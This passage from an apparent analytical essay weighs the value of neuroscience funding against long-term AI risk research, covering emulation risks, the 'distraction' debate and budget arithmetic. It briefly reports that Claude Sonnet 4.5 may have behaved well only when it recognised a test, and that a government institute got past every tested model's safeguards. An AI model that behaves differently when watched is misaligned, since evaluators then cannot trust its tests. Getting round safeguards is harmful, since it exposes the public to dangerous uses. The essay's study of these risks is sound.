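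Scientists might also try to copy a brain without understanding it. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes argues that this would be the safest kind of emulation, because anyone who changed parts of it at random would usually just break it. If scientists did understand how it worked, somebody could give it a cortex with ten times as many neurons, or replace its normal drives with a desire to raise a company's share price. But Byrnes thinks the safer method won't work. His example is the 1972 video game *Pong*, which the fastest modern computer can't run at normal speed if it has to simulate every transistor in the original machine. To make an emulation practical, scientists have to understand the brain well enough to know which details they can leave out.

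A single secret project could perhaps keep its discoveries from AI companies until it had finished. The critic doubts that such a large project could avoid leaks for so many years.

One reader objected that scientists would begin with flies and mice, check their work at each stage, and learn a lot before they got near a human mind. The reader added that an emulated mouse wouldn't take over the world, however long it ran. The critic answered that somebody else could take the mouse's cortex, greatly enlarge it and train it. This would work only if a mouse's cortex learns in much the same way as a person's and differs mainly in being smaller. This variant of the uniformity that Byrnes assumes is plausible, but nobody has shown it to be true.

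Byrnes seems to have become more pessimistic about emulation. In 2023 he thought that if scientists had a complete human connectome ready when they came to understand the brain, emulation might beat other forms of brain-like AGI by a year or two, given enough effort and luck. Now he agrees with the critic about projects that aim at a true human emulation, and his default guess is that a person who plans to do emulation research will do harm. He makes an exception for whole-brain connectomics, and remains enthusiastic about some projects of that kind. The critic has some sympathy with this exception, and names several other conditions that would change the verdict:

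- AI companies turn out to be much worse at using partial emulations than the critic expects.
- Emulation turns out to be fairly easy, so that scientists can go almost directly from nothing to a complete human mind.
- A model of the brain's electrical activity alone turns out to be easy to make and useful for safety.
- Another group has already discovered the brain's learning methods but hasn't yet turned them into a dangerous AI. An emulation project would then have little left to give away, and a race to finish it might make sense.

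The last condition has some basis in fact. The critic mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding. One neuroscientist there has said that the company collects data to support "the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain.

### Whether AI companies still need the brain

The same reader also thought the worry was largely out of date, because AI companies have no trouble making their systems more capable without help from neuroscientists. Saad (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, likewise contrasts the leading companies' impressive progress with modest progress towards detailed brain emulations, which may take decades. GPT-6 Astra's scores rose without any known new discovery about the brain, and Hinton and Hassabis both think neuroscience matters less to AI than it did. If language models reach AGI in the next few years, neuroscientists will have contributed very little. Byrnes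 accepts this, and says that if language models do reach AGI, they will do so too soon for any other research programme to matter.

But brains are still far better than AI at continual learning and data efficiency, two of Bouchard's six unsolved problems. A solution to either might be quite short, perhaps a rule for changing connections that fits on a page, and a company could try it on the computers it already owns. Neuroscience's small contribution to recent AI is therefore only weak reassurance. As the critic points out, scientists may simply not understand the brain well enough yet for AI researchers to borrow much from it.

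Such an insight could also matter more if governments restricted AI. Officials can count chips and inspect data centres, but they can't easily monitor a few people working on an idea with little computing power. If somebody found a method that learned as efficiently as a child, a limit on computing power might no longer prevent dangerous AI. The critic thinks this makes emulation research a threat to any long pause, since it would keep producing ideas for AI even though it isn't called AI research.

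The possible harms and benefits of brain research depend on similar conditions. A theory of the cortex could speed up dangerous AI, and a map of the reward circuits could help make AI safe, but both will arrive too late to matter much if AGI comes from language models by 2030. If language models stall and AGI takes until 2050, both could be important. So a funder who dismisses the danger because AI no longer needs the brain can't also count on the same research to make AI safe. The danger may arrive sooner than the benefit, because a company could add a better learning rule to its models within months, while it might take years to turn the drives behind a vole's attachment into something an AI can use.

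This worry is a reason to choose projects carefully, but it hardly applies to most brain research. The critic doesn't oppose neuroscience in general, and thinks ordinary research is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous models of the brain soon. For example, a better speech prosthesis has to decode what a person is trying to say, which reveals little about how a child learns to speak. The worry is much more serious for projects that aim to discover how the cortex learns, and Poggio's call for a great expansion of research on intelligence includes such projects.

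## Who benefits now, and whether long-term risk crowds out present harms

People who can't speak could use a better speech prosthesis today, whatever happens to AI. Such patients are a reason to fund brain research, and many people who would put it first have them in mind. Some also complain that talk of a distant catastrophe draws attention from people AI already harms, but those harms are mainly a reason to fund work on AI.

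### What patients have gained

The man with ALS whose implant lets him speak at 56 words a minute shows how much one patient can gain. A trial with one patient would normally prove little, but his result is hard to explain without the implant because people with advanced ALS don't recover their speech on their own. Such devices have helped very few people so far, since each user needs brain surgery and a decoder trained on their own neurons.

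Depression affects around 300 million people, and one recent treatment came partly from basic neuroscience. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a coil held against the head produces magnetic pulses that make neurons in the cortex fire. Doctors usually gave one session a day for about six weeks. Researchers at Stanford gave ten sessions a day for five days, using short bursts of pulses modelled on a rhythm that neuroscientists had found in rat brains. They also scanned each patient's brain to choose the target, a spot in the frontal cortex that tends to be less active when a deeper region involved in depression is more active.

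They tested this on 29 people whose depression had not responded to other treatments. Fourteen had the real treatment and 15 had a sham version. Four weeks later, scores on a standard depression scale had fallen by an average of 52.5% in the treated group and 11.1% in the sham group. Eleven of the 14 treated patients were free of depression at some point in those four weeks, compared with two of the 15 in the sham group. The US regulator cleared the treatment in 2022.

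The trial was small and short, and it can't show which of the changes mattered. British researchers later tested choosing the target from a map of the patient's brain connections. In their trial of 255 people, published in 2024, patients who received bursts aimed this way did no better over six months than patients who received ordinary stimulation aimed with a simpler scan. Both groups improved, though the trial had no sham group to show how many would have improved anyway. Magnetic stimulation seems to help many patients, but detailed knowledge of their brain connections may have added little.

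In 2015 Poggio predicted that research on intelligence would "eventually revolutionize education and learning" and that understanding mental health more deeply could lead to better treatments. The Stanford trial partly supports him, since patients got a better treatment. But nobody fully understands why the stimulation works, so the treatment came before the science, as safer boilers did.

In education, some of the most useful findings come from psychology. In a 2006 experiment, some students read a passage four times, while others read it once and then tried three times to recall it. A week later, those who had practised recall remembered 61% of its ideas, and those who had only reread it remembered 40%. Teachers can use this finding without knowing anything about neurons, but it is not a revolution in education. Poggio said the revolution would come "eventually", and the research he had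 in mind includes AI, so it is too early to call him wrong. But people have not yet benefited from that revolution.

### What AI users have gained

AI companies already use some of the methods of long-term AI risk research on the systems they sell. In a capability evaluation, for example, testers find out whether a model could help someone do something dangerous. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use the model without its safeguards scored 63%. The groups were small, and someone who can write a good plan may still be unable to build the weapon. But Anthropic decided it couldn't rule out a serious risk, and released the model with stricter safeguards, including filters that block help with such weapons.

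The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether people can get around safeguards like these. It reported in December 2025 that it had done so with every system it had tested. However, its experts needed about 10 minutes to get forbidden biological information from one model and more than seven hours to get it from another released six months later.

Interpretability has also given people who rely on tests of AI models a reason for caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, behaved much better in Anthropic's tests than earlier models, but it sometimes said it seemed to be in a test. Researchers found patterns of internal activity that seemed to represent fake or suspicious situations. When they suppressed these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so some of its good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. Google uses a simpler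 method for its Gemini models, in which small classifiers monitor the model's internal activity to catch attempts at misuse.

These benefits are hard to see. Nobody can identify the people whom a filter saved from an epidemic, or say whether there would have been one without it, whereas a man who can talk to his family again knows what he has gained. Much safety research is also remote from any user. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and found 2,182 about safety. Only 0.8% of these drew on systems in actual use, and 1.1% involved studies of people. These figures leave out much of the testing by companies and government institutes, which tends to appear in their own reports. Even so, brain research has a stronger claim to have helped identifiable people. It is becoming easier to identify who could benefit from long-term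 AI risk research too, since better ways to control AI agents would have helped the companies that agents broke into in 2026.

### The distraction argument

Critics of long-term AI risk research often say it does harm now by distracting people from other problems. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023), in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, explain how this might happen. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can't study every problem, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. If extinction becomes a global priority, surveillance, disinformation and biased decisions will get less attention than they need.

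Richards and colleagues consider this a bad trade because they think extinction by a rogue AI is very unlikely. They argue that such an AI would need people until machines ran the whole economy, from mines to power stations, and that people would have many chances to intervene before then. They compare the danger to an asteroid strike, which could also be catastrophic but gets little money because problems such as climate change are more pressing. They don't want research on extinction by AI to stop, but they don't think the risk should be as high a priority as pandemics and nuclear war.

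They also give an example of remedies that conflict. To prevent an uncontrollable AI, a government might restrict the publication of models and training data. But this would make it harder for outsiders to examine those models for bias, and the largest companies would have less competition.

AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of AI, puts more of the blame on a way of calculating. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, object to multiplying a small probability of extinction by a vast number of future people. Suppose, for example, that a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, and that a trillion people could live in the future. The expected benefit is:

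1,000,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000,000 lives

Few projects that help people today could match the estimated value of preventing extinction. Loi and colleagues accept that work on near and distant harms could in theory inform each other, but they think this fails when people use a method that always ranks extinction first. They add that the probabilities of extinction are only opinions collected from experts.

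They are right that the answer depends heavily on guesses. But people can worry about AI risk without counting future generations. If we count only the 8 billion people alive now, the same project saves an expected 8,000 lives, and many other projects could compete with that. Someone who thinks dangerous AI may arrive within ten years could reasonably calculate this way.

Brookings makes a more modest case, based on timing. It put urgent harms first partly because researchers' resources were becoming scarcer, and it welcomed governments paying less attention to existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit than at earlier ones. It thought there was plenty of time, partly because it saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents could do AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. METR's 2026 findings at Anthropic, though uncertain, make that view hard to defend.

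### What extinction headlines did to people's worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether people who read about extinction worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that stylistic differences wouldn't affect the results.

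Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how great their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. The *p*-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses, and chance alone would probably have made a few look correct.

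| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability of causing immediate harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
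| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. Only one of the seven results for immediate harms was a decrease. It came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. This is the best evidence for distraction in the three experiments, but the decrease didn't recur in the third. The published figures imply that the true change in the third experiment was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a fall of 0.42 is unlikely.

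*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

The caution is justified because a participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, whereas a minister with time for only one bill has to choose between them. Reading five headlines once is also very different from reading the news for years. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank harms or sign a petition for responsible AI, which is closer to a real choice, but their main results concern the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals,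 but leaves open whether institutions shift their funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

### Laws, careers and budgets

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, ask whether politicians concentrate on future AI, whether talk of extinction causes this, and whether it would distract them from present harms. As some evidence, they point out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, and Agüera y Arcas, on the other side, works for Google, so both have an interest in the answer.

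Events since then suggest that legislators can do both. In autumn 2025 Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks from advanced models and, two weeks later, one that requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. Nobody can know what California would have passed if people had never mentioned extinction. Biden's order is a more telling case. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 because he thought it burdened AI companies, so fear of extinction was not the reason people lost its protections against bias and fraud.

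Silva's figures are some evidence about whether safety research draws researchers away from AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), overtaking ethics papers. But ethics papers also rose, from 318 to 1,213 a year, and stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of a fast-growing total. If safety had drawn large numbers of researchers away from ethics, the share of ethics papers would probably have fallen. However, that share might have grown if safety had attracted fewer new students, and it did fall at the general AI conferences, to 4.2% in 2025.

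It is also unclear how much of this growth concerns distant catastrophe. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, account for 72% of the safety papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or controlling untrusted AI. Silva, who argues that safety research neglects Black people, finds that 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of this difference arises because she counts most research on social bias as ethics, but none of the 2,182 safety abstracts names a Black community.

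Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within either AI safety or AI ethics. That might mean the two fields seldom compete for the same people, or that students choose one field early and stay in it. To find out, someone would have to track researchers' careers and work out what they would otherwise have studied.

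The same difficulty applies to budgets, because a donor who funds AI safety might otherwise have funded malaria nets rather than bias audits. Loi and colleagues show that long-term AI risk has rich supporters, but to establish that it crowds out work on present harms, they would also have to show that the money would otherwise have gone to that work.

Concern about long-term risk could even draw attention to present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, and that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. The researchers work for campaign groups and tested messages on 1,063 people to find ones that persuade. If they are right, people who fear a catastrophe have a good reason to publicise present harms.

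### What the argument supports if it is true

If talk of extinction does distract people from present harms, the remedy would be to pay more attention to those harms, as the critics ask. In making this criticism, Blake Richards and his colleagues call for work on surveillance, manipulation, job losses and biased models. They don't ask for brain research, even though Richards is a neuroscientist who co-wrote the case for NeuroAI. Mitchell told a newspaper in 2024 that the focus on existential threats takes attention away from things that matter now. She also wants a better science of intelligence, but that needs a separate defence.

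If attention is scarce, brain research competes for it too. A parliamentary committee with time for one more hearing might reject one on extinction because it would displace one on biased hiring software. It should then reject a hearing on connectomes for the same reason. A new treatment for depression may well deserve the committee's time, but the reason would be its benefit to patients.

The claim that long-term AI risk distracts from present harms supports putting brain research first only if the money and people freed from AI risk research would go into brain research and do more good there than in work on present AI harms. Neither Richards and colleagues nor Loi and colleagues try to show this.

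### One mistake in a race and in a hospital

Present and long-term AI harms sometimes need the same remedy. Many American hospitals used a program to choose patients for extra care. Its developers wanted to find the sickest patients, but they trained it to predict how much each patient would cost. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and his colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. Working with the developers, they changed the program to predict health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

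The developers of the program that drove in circles had made much the same mistake. Alignment researchers study how to notice and correct a badly chosen target, so a good method could help patients now and help people control more capable systems later.

The overlap is only partial. Obermeyer's team could compare the program's predictions with patients' records, and the program did nothing to hide its mistake. An AI that recognised such a check might behave well only during the check, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have done. Long-term AI risk research has to deal with this possibility, which hardly arises in an ordinary bias audit.

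Present harms might also make a later catastrophe more likely, as *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues. Loi and colleagues suggest that human rights violations could do this by weakening democracy, after which governments fail to cooperate and so can't deal with threats to everyone's survival. This is plausible, but each step needs evidence, and Loi and colleagues admit that more research is needed on whether people neglect risks of this kind.

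A remedy for one harm can cause another. Silva cites papers which found that filters for toxic language, and some alignment training, harm speakers of African American English. A safety team that only checks whether a filter stops dangerous requests would miss this. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) say in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that the two fields have few chances to correct each other. They found that both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, but 95.4% of the papers they studied don't seriously engage with the other field. Even without reconciling the fields, one team could do better by testing the same filter on dangerous requests and on harmless sentences in African American English.

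## What the next dollar and the next researcher achieve

The world spends far more on brain research than on long-term AI risk research, perhaps 70 times as much. With that much money, brain research has probably funded many of its best ideas already, so the next dollar spent on it may achieve less than a dollar spent on AI risk research, even if brain research matters more as a whole. The size of the difference depends on what counts as brain research, and a dollar spent on a small project such as mapping the reward circuits can achieve more than one spent on AI risk research.

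### What the two fields spend

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, is a major funder of neuroscience. Mesa (2025) found in *Establishing a baseline* that NIH's neuroscience grants grew from $4.2 billion in 2008 to $10.5 billion in 2024. After inflation, the increase was about 70%. The total covers every grant that NIH classes as neuroscience, including work on diseases such as Alzheimer's that may reveal little about how brains produce intelligence. Comparisons with 2025 are risky because NIH (2026) changed its method to reduce double counting, so some budgets appear to fall even though nobody cut them.

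Governments and non-profits worldwide probably spent about $20 billion a year on neuroscience in the early 2020s, though this is a rough estimate, give or take 25%. It excludes spending by drug companies and investors. According to Crunchbase News figures reposted by Media Survey, neuroscience start-ups raised $896 million in 2024 and were on track for $1.4 billion in 2025, including $650 million for the brain-implant company Neuralink. Among large private research programmes, the Allen Institute for Brain Science spends roughly $100 million a year and the Janelia campus, which released the fly connectome, spends about $130 million.

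NIH's BRAIN Initiative, which pays for new ways to record, map and influence brains, is closer to the study of natural intelligence than most of NIH's neuroscience is. Its budget combines regular funding with a temporary supplement that Congress created in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016.

| Fiscal year | Regular funding | Cures Act supplement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $468 million | $152 million | $620 million |
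| 2023 | $230 million | $450 million | $680 million |
| 2024 | $230 million | $172 million | $402 million |
| 2025 | $230 million | $91 million | $321 million |
| 2026 | $234 million | $195 million | $429 million |
| 2027, if regular funding stays the same | $234 million | None | $234 million |

The figures up to 2025 come from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, and Society for Neuroscience (2026) confirms the total for 2026. Congress halved the regular funding in 2023, but a jump in the supplement that year hid the cut. Cory Miller, a neuroscientist quoted in The Transmitter's *U.S. BRAIN Initiative set to lose $81 million this year*, warned of a cumulative loss of about $1 billion by 2026. The loss was about $890 million measured against the 2023 budget.

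The supplement ends after 2026. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations have asked for $468 million for 2027, which would restore regular funding to its 2022 level. NIH as a whole seems safer. *House puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research, cuts CDC by $1 billion* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that a House committee approved a 0.2% increase after the president requested a $5.2 billion cut. The Senate's bill, released in November, proposes $49 billion, according to WWNR Radio's *Capito Announces Proposed $110 Million for West Virginia Projects*.

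An agency can fund fewer laboratories even when its budget stays the same. NIH awarded 37% fewer neuroscience grants in 2025 than in 2024, and The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill* attributes this partly to a policy of paying for several years of a grant at once. Suppose an agency has $100 million a year and gives each laboratory $1 million a year for five years. In a normal year, it spends $80 million on existing grants and $20 million on 20 new ones. If it has to pay for all five years of each new grant upfront, that $20 million covers only four.

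Spending on long-term AI risk research is harder to count because much of the research takes place in companies that don't publish what they spend. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. The team broke up within a year, and *Fortune* reported that it had never received that much. Outside the companies, Coefficient Giving offered about $40 million in early 2025 for technical safety research. Britain's AI Security Institute has had about £66 million a year, part of which pays for work on misuse and other nearer-term dangers.

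Another way to estimate the total is to count people. About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025 (600 on technical research and 500 on policy and other work), up from about 400 in 2022. If we assume each costs $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, the field costs $275 million a year. But salaries at AI companies can be much higher, and this estimate leaves out computing power, so the true total might be closer to $1 billion.

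### How much good a doubling has to do

On the logarithmic funding curve used earlier, each doubling of a field's budget *R* adds the same amount of good, *k*. A funder who wants to double a $200 million field has to find $200 million, while doubling a $20 billion field takes $20 billion. In symbols, the total good is *k* log<sub>2</sub> *R*, plus a constant, and the next dollar adds:

*k* / (*R* ln 2) ≈ 1.44 *k*/*R*

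The factor of 1.44 is the same for both fields, so comparing them only requires *k*/*R*. As an illustration, suppose neuroscience has $20 billion a year and AI risk research has $200 million. The next dollar does equally good work in both if:

*k*<sub>brain</sub> / $20 billion = *k*<sub>AI risk</sub> / $200 million

A doubling of neuroscience must therefore do 100 times as much good as a doubling of AI risk research. The current figures give a range of answers:

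| Brain research budget | AI risk research budget | Times as much good a doubling of brain research must do |
|---|---|---|
| World neuroscience, $20 billion | Staff estimate, $275 million | 73 |
| World neuroscience, high estimate, $25 billion | Staff estimate, $275 million | 91 |
| World neuroscience, low estimate, $15 billion | High estimate, $1 billion | 15 |
| NIH neuroscience grants, $10.5 billion | Staff estimate, $275 million | 38 |
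| BRAIN Initiative in 2026, $429 million | Staff estimate, $275 million | 1.6 |

Brain research looks much better in the last row partly because that row defines the field more narrowly. If a $20 billion field is divided into 20 equal parts, each part has a twentieth of the money, and doubling one part's funding does a twentieth of the good of doubling the whole field's. The next dollar therefore achieves exactly what it did before. A small part of neuroscience is a better use of money than the whole only if its share of the good is larger than its share of the funding.

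Doubling neuroscience research might do 73 times as much good as doubling AI risk research. People lost about 530 million years of healthy life to neurological and psychiatric disorders in 2019, roughly a fifth of the total lost to all disease and injury. The comparison depends mostly on how much doubling AI risk research would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The next table assumes that this catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average, and excludes everyone who might live later.

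| Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | Expected years of life saved | Years a doubling of neuroscience must save | Equivalent in brain disorders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 320 million | 23 billion | All of them for 44 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.2 million | 230 million | All of them for about five months |
| 1 in 10 million | 32,000 | 2.3 million | All of them for less than two days |

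Neuroscientists have no realistic hope of passing the test in the top row by treating disease. They could probably pass the bottom row's test, since a treatment that removed 1% of the burden would do it in under six months. Two people who agree about everything in the budget tables may still want to fund different fields if one thinks AI risk research has a one in 1,000 effect and the other thinks it has a one in 10 million effect.

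The curve is also somewhat uncertain. A young field can have too few experienced people to supervise newcomers, so doubling its budget in a year might achieve little until it has trained some. An old field can become productive again when it gets better instruments. And a sudden cut may leave skilled people and expensive microscopes idle, so restoring a little of the money could achieve a good deal. All of these would make the next dollar in brain research look somewhat better than *k*/*R* implies, but the effects would have to be very large to close a 73-fold gap.

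### When a small brain project wins

The research that Byrnes wants, on the circuits behind inborn social drives, gets only a tiny part of neuroscience's money. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people spend $5 million a year on it. Adding one dollar there is as good as adding one to AI risk research if a doubling does just 5/275, or one fifty-fifth, as much good. For the budget of Marblestone and Payne's mapping project, $30 million a year, the calculation has to count how many doublings the money buys:

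reward circuits: log<sub>2</sub>(35/5) = 2.8 doublings

AI risk research: log<sub>2</sub>(305/275) = 0.15 doublings

Doubling research on reward circuits now needs to do about one nineteenth as much good as doubling AI risk research. This test is harder than the one for a single dollar, because doubling the research would use up the cheapest gains, but it is still far easier than the test for neuroscience as a whole.

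The answer depends heavily on the $5 million figure, which is invented. Laboratories that study hunger, sleep or addiction also learn about these circuits, and if their relevant work comes to $100 million a year, the project adds only 0.38 doublings. Each doubling would then have to do about two fifths as much good as a doubling of AI risk research. A funder should therefore find out what existing grants already cover before calling the subject neglected.

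The smooth curve may also be the wrong model for a brain map, because a project that runs out of money after buying its microscopes may produce nothing of use. *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models*, a Transmitter article by someone who managed a large American programme to map brain circuits, argues that several advances in neuroscience need about $100 million each. It says the map of an adult fruit fly's brain nearly didn't happen. Janelia had to image the brain, a US intelligence research agency had to pay for tools to trace the neurons, and the BRAIN Initiative had to support the analysis, but nobody had planned for all three to do so.

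A new BRAIN programme offers around $1 million a year to teams of three to six investigators, according to The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026). The mapping project would cost as much as funding 30 such teams, but 30 teams working separately would be unlikely to produce five complete maps between them.

A project like this is better judged by what success would be worth and how likely it is. The maps could improve AI safety only if all five steps described earlier succeeded, from finishing the maps to producing something that suits the AI that people are building. If each step had a 50% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the chance of all five succeeding would be 1 in 32.

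The same $30 million a year would give AI risk research 0.15 of a doubling for five years. The project breaks even on safety grounds if:

value of success × 1/32 = 0.15 doublings

So success would have to be worth nearly five doublings of AI risk research, each lasting five years. If each step had an 80% chance, the chain would succeed about a third of the time, and success would need to be worth just under half a doubling. Nobody knows these probabilities well enough to say which case is more realistic. A funder could learn a lot from the first year's pilot sample before paying for the rest. For anyone who also values the benefits to medicine, success would not need to reduce AI risk as much.

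A donor with $1 million to give has a different problem, because the gift matters only if the project gets the rest of its money elsewhere. If the project needs $150 million and the donor thinks other contributions are equally likely to total any amount from zero to $300 million, the chance that this $1 million makes the difference is about 1 in 300. The gift's expected value is the value of the project multiplied by that chance. Small gifts therefore still have value when fixed costs are large, but it becomes important to know what other funders intend to do.

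The same former programme manager wants a private institute for intelligence science, which would need at least $1 billion to start. He expects it to support itself within a decade, partly by selling "more capable AI systems". He also predicts that mapping the circuits behind decision-making would quickly lead to language models that reason better. This may attract investors, but if you fear that brain research will speed up dangerous AI, it means the next dollar could do harm. In that case *k* is negative, and a small budget is not a reason to increase it.

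### Whether the money could go elsewhere

These comparisons help only someone who can choose between the fields, and the largest funders mostly can't. Congress funds NIH for health research, and NIH would not receive the savings if Coefficient Giving stopped funding AI safety. The BRAIN Initiative's budget fell by $359 million between 2023 and 2025, more than the staff estimate of spending on all AI risk research. The whole fall came from the Cures Act supplement, whose yearly amounts Congress had set in advance, and AI safety researchers did not cause it or receive the money.

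Some money can move between the two fields. Neuroscientists get about 60% of their funding from governments, according to the 33 whom The Transmitter surveyed for *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025). The sample is small, but it suggests that private donors and companies provide a substantial share. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety, gave about $6 million in 2016 and 2018 to the MIT laboratory of Ed Boyden, who develops tools for studying brains. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to health research and what it calls AI resilience, without setting a deadline for spending it. If a tenth of that went to long-term AI risk over ten years, it would add $250 million a year and nearly double the field's funding as estimated here.

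So the fields compete for some philanthropic money, and perhaps for parts of the National Science Foundation's budget, from which Marblestone and Payne want to fund their maps. But if Congress doesn't restore the BRAIN Initiative's budget, the money will likely go to other health research, other public spending or lower taxes. AI risk research is probably one of the less likely uses.

### What a neuroscience student should do

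People move between fields more easily than public money does. The Transmitter reports that neuroscience now recruits more people from mathematics and physics than it did fifty years ago, and fewer from philosophy and psychology. Someone who can analyse the activity of 10,000 neurons has many of the skills needed to analyse a neural network. But researchers who leave neuroscience may join AI companies that want more capable products instead of working on safety. Many neuroscientists expect closer ties with industry as public funding falls.

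People in effective altruism often advise students against taking a doctorate in neuroscience for the sake of AI safety. Their main reason is that several years of studying brain anatomy and scanning methods would be of little use in AI safety. Students who want to know what people value would usually learn more from psychology, and at lower cost. Some of this advice comes from psychologists, who admit to a bias in favour of their own subject, but their methods do cost much less: about $5 for one person to answer a short survey on moral decisions, compared with about $500 an hour to put one person in a brain scanner.

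The advisers make exceptions for students who would study how neural networks represent information or how brains learn, or who would do purely computational work. They also point out that places on computer science doctorates are very hard to get, while neuroscience professors badly want students who can program. A student could get most of a computer scientist's training in a neuroscience department. But Byrnes thinks research on how brains learn is the kind most likely to speed up dangerous AI, so the advice might help a student's career but harm safety.

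The formula for money works for people too. The Society for Neuroscience has around 30,000 members, about 27 times as many as the 1,100 people in AI safety. By that formula, doubling the neuroscience workforce must do 27 times as much good as doubling the AI safety workforce for the two careers to be equally valuable. This assumes that researchers are interchangeable, which they plainly aren't. If a scientist is ten times as productive in neuroscience as she would be in AI safety, the doubling only needs to do 2.7 times as much good, and she may well be right to stay.

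The effect of a researcher leaving neuroscience also depends on who would replace her. A popular laboratory can fill a vacant doctoral position with a student who is nearly as good, so neuroscience loses only the difference between the two. An expert in tracing brain tissue may have no replacement, and a mapping project might stop without him. Neuroscience currently has fewer new grants to offer, so some trained people will leave regardless of the advice they get. AI safety could employ some of them with little loss to brain research.

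The advantage of joining AI safety shrinks as more people join. The field grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025, to 2.75 times as many people. Under the formula, the next person to join adds only 36% of the value that a newcomer added in 2022. The policy side grew fastest, from about 100 people to 500. A student who starts a five-year doctorate now should ask how crowded the field will be when she finishes and, if AGI may come by 2032, whether five years is too long to prepare.

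### Small probabilities and very large stakes

The table of catastrophes included only people alive today. Many supporters of AI risk research also count future generations, in the kind of calculation that Loi and colleagues criticise. In 2013 Bostrom estimated that Earth alone could support at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>, would then save an expected 100 million lives.

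The philosopher David Thorstad thinks such calculations contain mistakes that inflate the answer. In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2023), he points out that people would have to survive every later century as well as this one to secure all those lives. Bostrom's figure assumes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years, which is ten million centuries. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, people would have to keep the risk of extinction to about 2 in a million per century on average. A seemingly tiny improvement in the odds would therefore require almost perfect safety for a very long time.

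Thorstad's *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022) examines what follows if the risk stays high. Let *p* be the probability of extinction in each century, and let *v* be the value of each century that people survive. The expected value of the future is:

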